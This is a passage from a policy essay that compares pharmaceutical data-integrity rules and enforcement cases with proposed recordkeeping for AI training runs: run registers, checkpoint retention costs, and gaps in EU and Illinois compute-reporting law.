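Paper records need a different control, because an analyst could throw away a worksheet and fill in a new one. The FDA suggests bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered sets of blank forms that the laboratory counts when it issues them and again when they are returned. The laboratory keeps any spoiled form in the permanent record, with a written reason for replacing it. A gap in the numbers is enough to start an investigation, even if nobody knows what was on the missing form.

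The duty to keep everything covers data generated to meet a manufacturing requirement, so it leaves out much early research. But the FDA asks for other records related to manufacturing, such as shipping documents that could help reconstruct what happened. Inspectors can also read some emails, such as one a manager used to authorise a batch's release.

### Able Laboratories and Ranbaxy

In 2005, FDA inspectors found that Able Laboratories, a generic-drug manufacturer in New Jersey, had failing test results on its computers that were missing from the paper records it used to release batches. Staff had replaced failing data with passing data, and the quality unit hadn't been reviewing the audit trails. Able recalled its products and went bankrupt the same year. Four former employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007.

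Ranbaxy, an Indian generic-drug manufacturer, gave the FDA false dates for some of its stability tests, in which manufacturers test stored samples at fixed intervals to check that a drug will last until its expiry date. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months later than it reported. It also ran several tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, had reported the company to the authorities. In 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims.

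At Able, the electronic data contradicted the paper record. An inspector who read only the final reports would have had little reason to suspect either company. In its guide for inspecting drug laboratories, the FDA therefore tells inspectors to watch the laboratory at work and examine its raw data.

### European and British rules

The EU's equivalent rules are in its guide to good manufacturing practice, where Chapter 4 covers documentation and Annex 11 covers computer systems. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, companies should *consider* building an audit trail into the system on the basis of a risk assessment, while the US regulation requires one.

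On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on new versions of both texts and a new annex on artificial intelligence. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* explains that EU inspectors drafted them with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates. The draft of Chapter 4 is 17 pages long, compared with 9 for the version it would replace, according to *EMA* (2025), an early assessment of the changes.

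Neither revision was final in June 2026. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reported that officials had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 but were still working through about 2,900 on Annex 11. GMP Publishing's *EMA* notes that the inspectors' work plan for 2026–2028 sets most of its deadlines for the last quarter of 2028. Companies may therefore have to wait some time for the whole set.

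The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, finished its data-integrity guidance in March 2018, nine months before the FDA. The British guidance is broader because it also covers laboratory safety studies and clinical trials. Unger points out in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that the FDA was late to publish guidance, though it had been enforcing the rules since the early 2000s.

### How well do the rules work?

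The rules have not ended the problem. The requirement for complete laboratory data dates from 1978, yet 40 years later the FDA reported that its inspectors had found more and more data-integrity violations in recent years. These had led to warning letters, import bans and court-supervised agreements. The audit-trail rule has been in force since 1997, but Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering association ISPE, gives a practitioner's opinion that it is one of the industry's most under-implemented requirements for computer systems.

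The rise in violations may mean that companies were hiding more results, or that inspectors had become better at reading electronic records. Nobody has counted all the failing results that laboratories produced, so nobody can calculate what share disappeared. The Barr case suggests that bad practice was once fairly open, because Barr defended its two-out-of-three rule partly by arguing that other companies did the same. The New Jersey court didn't accept this as an excuse.

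Inspection alone may not be enough to change a company's behaviour. In 1992 the FDA's inspectors listed 122 criticisms at Barr's two sites, many of them repeated from earlier visits. Barr's investigations improved only shortly before the ruling, and the judge noted that the company had been changing its practices since the government first threatened to sue.

Even a well-run audit trail covers only the systems it monitors. If an analyst tests a sample on an unconnected instrument and throws away the printout, the software has no deletion to record. An inspector would have to notice that some of the sample was missing, find the test in the instrument's own memory, or hear about it from someone who was there. The FDA requires companies to formally investigate tips about falsified records, regardless of the source, and invites people to report suspicions directly to the agency.

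## Which of those rules would work for AI training records?

Most of the drug rules could work for large training runs. A developer could register every run above a set size, write down its purpose before it starts, explain in writing why it abandoned a run, review deletions, and keep selected checkpoints. Applying the rules to every small experiment would be impractical, because a project can include thousands of them and training has no equivalent of a failing test. Neither the EU's documentation form nor Illinois's new audit law requires developers to keep records of failed or abandoned runs.

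### Earlier proposals

Several writers have applied ideas from drug regulation to AI, but for other purposes. IntuitionLabs' *Data Integrity in AI* (2026), a vendor's guide, applies ALCOA+ to machine learning in regulated industries. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) matches the original ALCOA elements to a cryptographic proof that a published dataset is the intended one, but concedes that such a proof can support but not replace a company's quality system. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines an approval process for advanced AI, modelled on drug and aircraft regulation, that would include monitoring during training.

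None of these uses the drug rules to work out how much compute belongs to a model, so the rule-by-rule comparison below is new.

Many other proposals for AI records focus on reproducing the finished model. *Know Your Model (KYM)* (2021) would require records complete enough to replicate a model's results. A commenter quoted in NTIA's *AI System Documentation*, a US government document, wanted developers to keep at least what they would need to retrain the model. Under either standard, Hugging Face could have discarded all records of SmolLM3's abandoned first trillion tokens of training, because nobody needs those records to reproduce the released version.

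HITRUST, an organisation that sets security standards, has a draft audit test with a similar gap. In its example, the auditor samples released models and checks that the documentation links each one to its training data and configuration, so abandoned models would never be sampled.

*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026), which concerns AI models used in drug trials, comes a little closer. It recommends storing training logs, and recording the loss figures if developers use them to choose between models. That would leave some record of the models they rejected.

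### Five drug rules and their equivalents

| Drug rule | Equivalent for training |
|---|---|
| Keep complete data from every test | Register every run above a set size |
| Record work as it happens | Label each run's purpose at launch |
| Investigate failing results | Give a written reason for abandoning a large run |
| Review the audit trail | Review deleted, renamed and relabelled runs |
| Keep the original records | Keep selected checkpoints |

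#### A register of large runs

In the EU, 10²³ FLOP would be a convenient cut-off for the register. It is 1% of the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission already uses it to help identify general-purpose models. The cut-off also limits the number of entries:

**Maximum number of entries = total compute ÷ cut-off**

The invented developer's cluster could perform 1.68 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, so it could fit at most 168 runs of that size. The actual number would be much lower, because the main run, the abandoned attempt, the three branches and the synthetic text would need six entries, and the ablations and sweeps could add no more than 30.

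The cut-off should apply to a run's planned size as well as its actual size. Otherwise, a developer could keep a failing run off the register by stopping it early.

Smaller runs could share one entry giving their number and total GPU-hours, taken from the scheduler. An auditor could then compare the register with the cluster's total chip time, much as a drug inspector compares the tablets a laboratory received with the tablets it used. Without the shared entry, a developer could run 1,000 experiments of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, a total of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of them would appear on the register.

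#### Labels and written reasons

Before anyone knows the result of a run, the developer should record in its entry whether it is a candidate for release. An administrator could configure the scheduler to block any large job that has no entry. The entry should also name the person responsible. If an AI agent launched the run, the entry should identify both the agent and the person who authorised it, because a shared "research agent" account would be as uninformative as a shared laboratory login.

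A drug laboratory has to find out whether a failing result was real, because the batch may be bad. A developer can abandon a training run for any reason, so a written explanation would mainly help the auditor attribute the run's compute. It should cover what happened, who decided to stop, and whether later work used any of the run's weights or data. One paragraph would be enough to explain SmolLM3's seed bug.

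The developer should have to write the record within a fixed time, such as 30 days after the run stops, so that it can't wait to see which entry would give the lower compute total.

#### Reviewing deletions

Drug companies often review audit trails before releasing a batch. A developer could likewise review deletions, renamed files and changed labels before submitting a compute figure. Someone outside the training team should do the review, and the people who can delete scheduler records should not be responsible for the training runs.

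Training programs delete old checkpoints constantly, so reading the record of every deletion would waste time. The reviewer could skip automatic deletions that follow a written schedule and look at manual deletions, changes to the schedule, and anything that affects a registered run.

### What would it cost to keep the checkpoints?

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, puts a full checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model at 912 gigabytes. A hundred such checkpoints would take up 91 terabytes. Most of a checkpoint is optimiser state, which accounts for 90 of the 105 gigabytes in the group's example of an 8-billion-parameter model.

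Glenn Lockwood, who writes about storage for large computers, gives a rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter. This gives 1.12 terabytes per checkpoint, or 112 terabytes for a hundred. The difference is probably because training programs vary in which values they save and which number formats they use.

Either total would fit on two drives like the 61.44-terabyte one tested in StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints*. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 91 terabytes would cost about $22,000 a year, or $220,000 over ten years. The invented main run's 4.79 million GPU-hours would cost $7 million to $14 million at $1.50–$3 an hour, so ten years of storage would add 1.5–3% to that cost. Backup copies would cost extra.

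A hundred checkpoints would be enough for the invented project. Keeping one every 250 billion tokens would take 60 for the main run, 20 for the abandoned attempt and six across the three branches. The developer could use the remaining 14 to keep the last checkpoint before each rollback.

The developer would already have saved many more checkpoints than this to recover from crashes, so it would only have to change which ones it deletes. MLCommons suggests about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, or 155 a day on 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, the invented main run would save about 40 a day on its 4,096 chips.

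| Checkpoints kept | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Selected ones from the whole project | 100 | 91 terabytes |
| All those saved for recovery in the main run | About 1,930 | 1.8 petabytes |
| One for every step of the main run | 937,500 | 855 petabytes |

The last row shows what *AI Integrity* (2026) would require, because it says a comprehensive audit trail needs a snapshot at each training step. The paper addresses sabotage, and someone could tamper with a model's weights between any two steps. Compute accounting doesn't need such a dense record, because hidden compute large enough to affect a legal threshold normally takes many steps.

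A developer could save more space by keeping only the weights for some checkpoints, at 140 gigabytes each. The auditor could still use the weights to test whether two models are related, but would need the optimiser state to replay the training. The choice matters more for larger models. MLCommons puts a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at 15 terabytes, so a hundred of them would take 1.5 petabytes.

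Other records add to the expense of keeping checkpoints. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that logs, experiment files and dataset versions can also run to terabytes, and take time and expertise to interpret.

### Where the comparison is weakest

#### Experiments resemble drug discovery

Manufacturing rules apply to products with an established recipe and specification. Chemists looking for a new drug have neither, so early discovery is largely outside those rules. They aren't expected to write an investigation for each of 10,000 compounds that had no effect.

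Ablations look much more like discovery than manufacturing. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a way to verify training in scientific research, points out that researchers treat a model's design and training procedure as an open search problem. A record-keeping system therefore can't require them to fix the procedure in advance.

The final run is closer to manufacturing because it has a configuration, a planned length and an intended product. But the Marin team changed its model's design halfway through. The register has to allow such changes, as long as the developer dates them, explains them and keeps the original plan.

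#### There is no pass mark

AI training runs have no required loss comparable to the fixed specification a drug batch must meet. Before launching one run, Marin published the loss it expected, but a worse result wouldn't have made the model illegal to release.

An auditor can use the developer's own plan instead. A run would need an explanation if it stopped well short of its planned tokens, returned to an earlier checkpoint, or finished as a release candidate but was never released. However, a developer could write a plan so vague that no run would depart from it. Drug manufacturers also write their own retesting plans, but regulators can object to a bad one. Including a planned token count in the launch entry would leave less room for vagueness.

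The consequences of a missing record differ too. A hidden test result may mean that patients take a bad drug. A hidden training run makes the compute figure too low but doesn't change how safe or dangerous the model is. This is a good argument for keeping the rules light, but not for having none, because the figure can determine whether a developer has to assess the model's risks at all.

#### Runs are far more numerous

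Kyutai's team logged about 13 runs a day for Moshi, and more than 40% of them failed. That is too many failures to investigate each one as a drug laboratory would.

But a small share of those runs used most of the compute. With a cut-off of one GPU-year, the team would have had only four failures to explain. In the invented project, the six largest entries would cover nearly 80% of the declared compute on the cluster.

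That reply depends on a few runs using most of the compute, which may not hold if developers know the cut-off and keep their experiments just below it. The auditor would see this change in the combined entry for small runs, and would have a reason to sample those runs if they took half of the cluster's time.

#### Inspectors have less power

*Certified Safe* quotes an earlier study by Stein and Dunlop, who describe the FDA as able to inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems at will. The FDA has decades of experience with such inspections, and companies still hid results. AI regulators are only starting, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

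Without inspections, a register would mostly help developers that want to be accurate. A dishonest company could leave a run out of the register and delete the scheduler's records, so the auditor would still need outside evidence such as a cloud provider's bills.

### What AI laws already require

#### The EU's documentation form

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns those requirements into a Model Documentation Form. The form is a year older than the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so it may not match the current annex in every detail.

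The provider has to give the EU's AI Office several facts about training if the office asks for them:

- training time in calendar days and in chip-days for each type of chip;
- total compute in FLOP, to at least two significant figures, and the method used to measure or estimate it;
- the energy used;
- the amount of data, and any models used to generate synthetic data;
- a general description of the training stages and the reasons for the main design choices.

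The form has no field for failed or abandoned runs, and its "model dependencies" field covers only models that were already on the market. If the main run in the invented example had started from the abandoned attempt's checkpoint, that parent wouldn't appear in the field, even though its compute would push the EU total over the threshold. A provider might mention it in the description of training, which has a recommended length of 400 words.

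The chip-days are also imprecise, because the provider can round them to one significant figure. The invented model's ancestor runs took about 213,000 H100-days, which the provider could enter as 2 × 10⁵. That entry would be correct for anything from 150,000 to 250,000. This range spans 2.4 million GPU-hours, enough for about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is twice the gap between the invented model's EU total and the threshold.

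Providers that sign the Code must update the form when the facts change and keep earlier versions until 10 years after the model goes on the market. This resembles the drug rule against obscuring earlier entries. If a provider raised its compute figure from 8.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to keep both versions. However, the 10-year commitment covers the documentation, and the Code doesn't list the job records or checkpoints behind it. The documentation is also due only when a model goes on the market, so a model abandoned before then never needs a form.

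The Code's separate chapter for models with systemic risk requires signatories to keep detailed records of safety and risk-management work for at least 10 years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A failed pre-training run wouldn't normally count as safety work.

The gap is consistent with the Commission's counting rule, which exempts experiments that contribute only through lessons learnt by humans. But an auditor can't confirm that a run was exempt if the developer kept no records of it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying undeclared training runs.

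#### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of compute includes the original training run and later modifications, as California's does, but doesn't mention abandoned runs.

From 1 January 2028, developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

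The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, among other duties, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although it can restrict note-taking and copying. It must keep the full audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward. The law doesn't require a list of training runs, and the report developers must publish about each new model doesn't have to include a compute figure.

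Whether a developer needs an audit also depends on the compute figure that an auditor would check. A developer that wrongly estimates its largest model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ operations will conclude that the law doesn't cover it, so it won't hire an auditor who might find the mistake.

An employee could report the error, as Dinesh Thakur reported Ranbaxy. But the Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who operates the cluster and notices a missing training run may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

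A developer covered by the Act could voluntarily bring its training records into the audit by including a run register in its safety framework. Illinois requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor would have to check the register. If the developer failed to keep it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.
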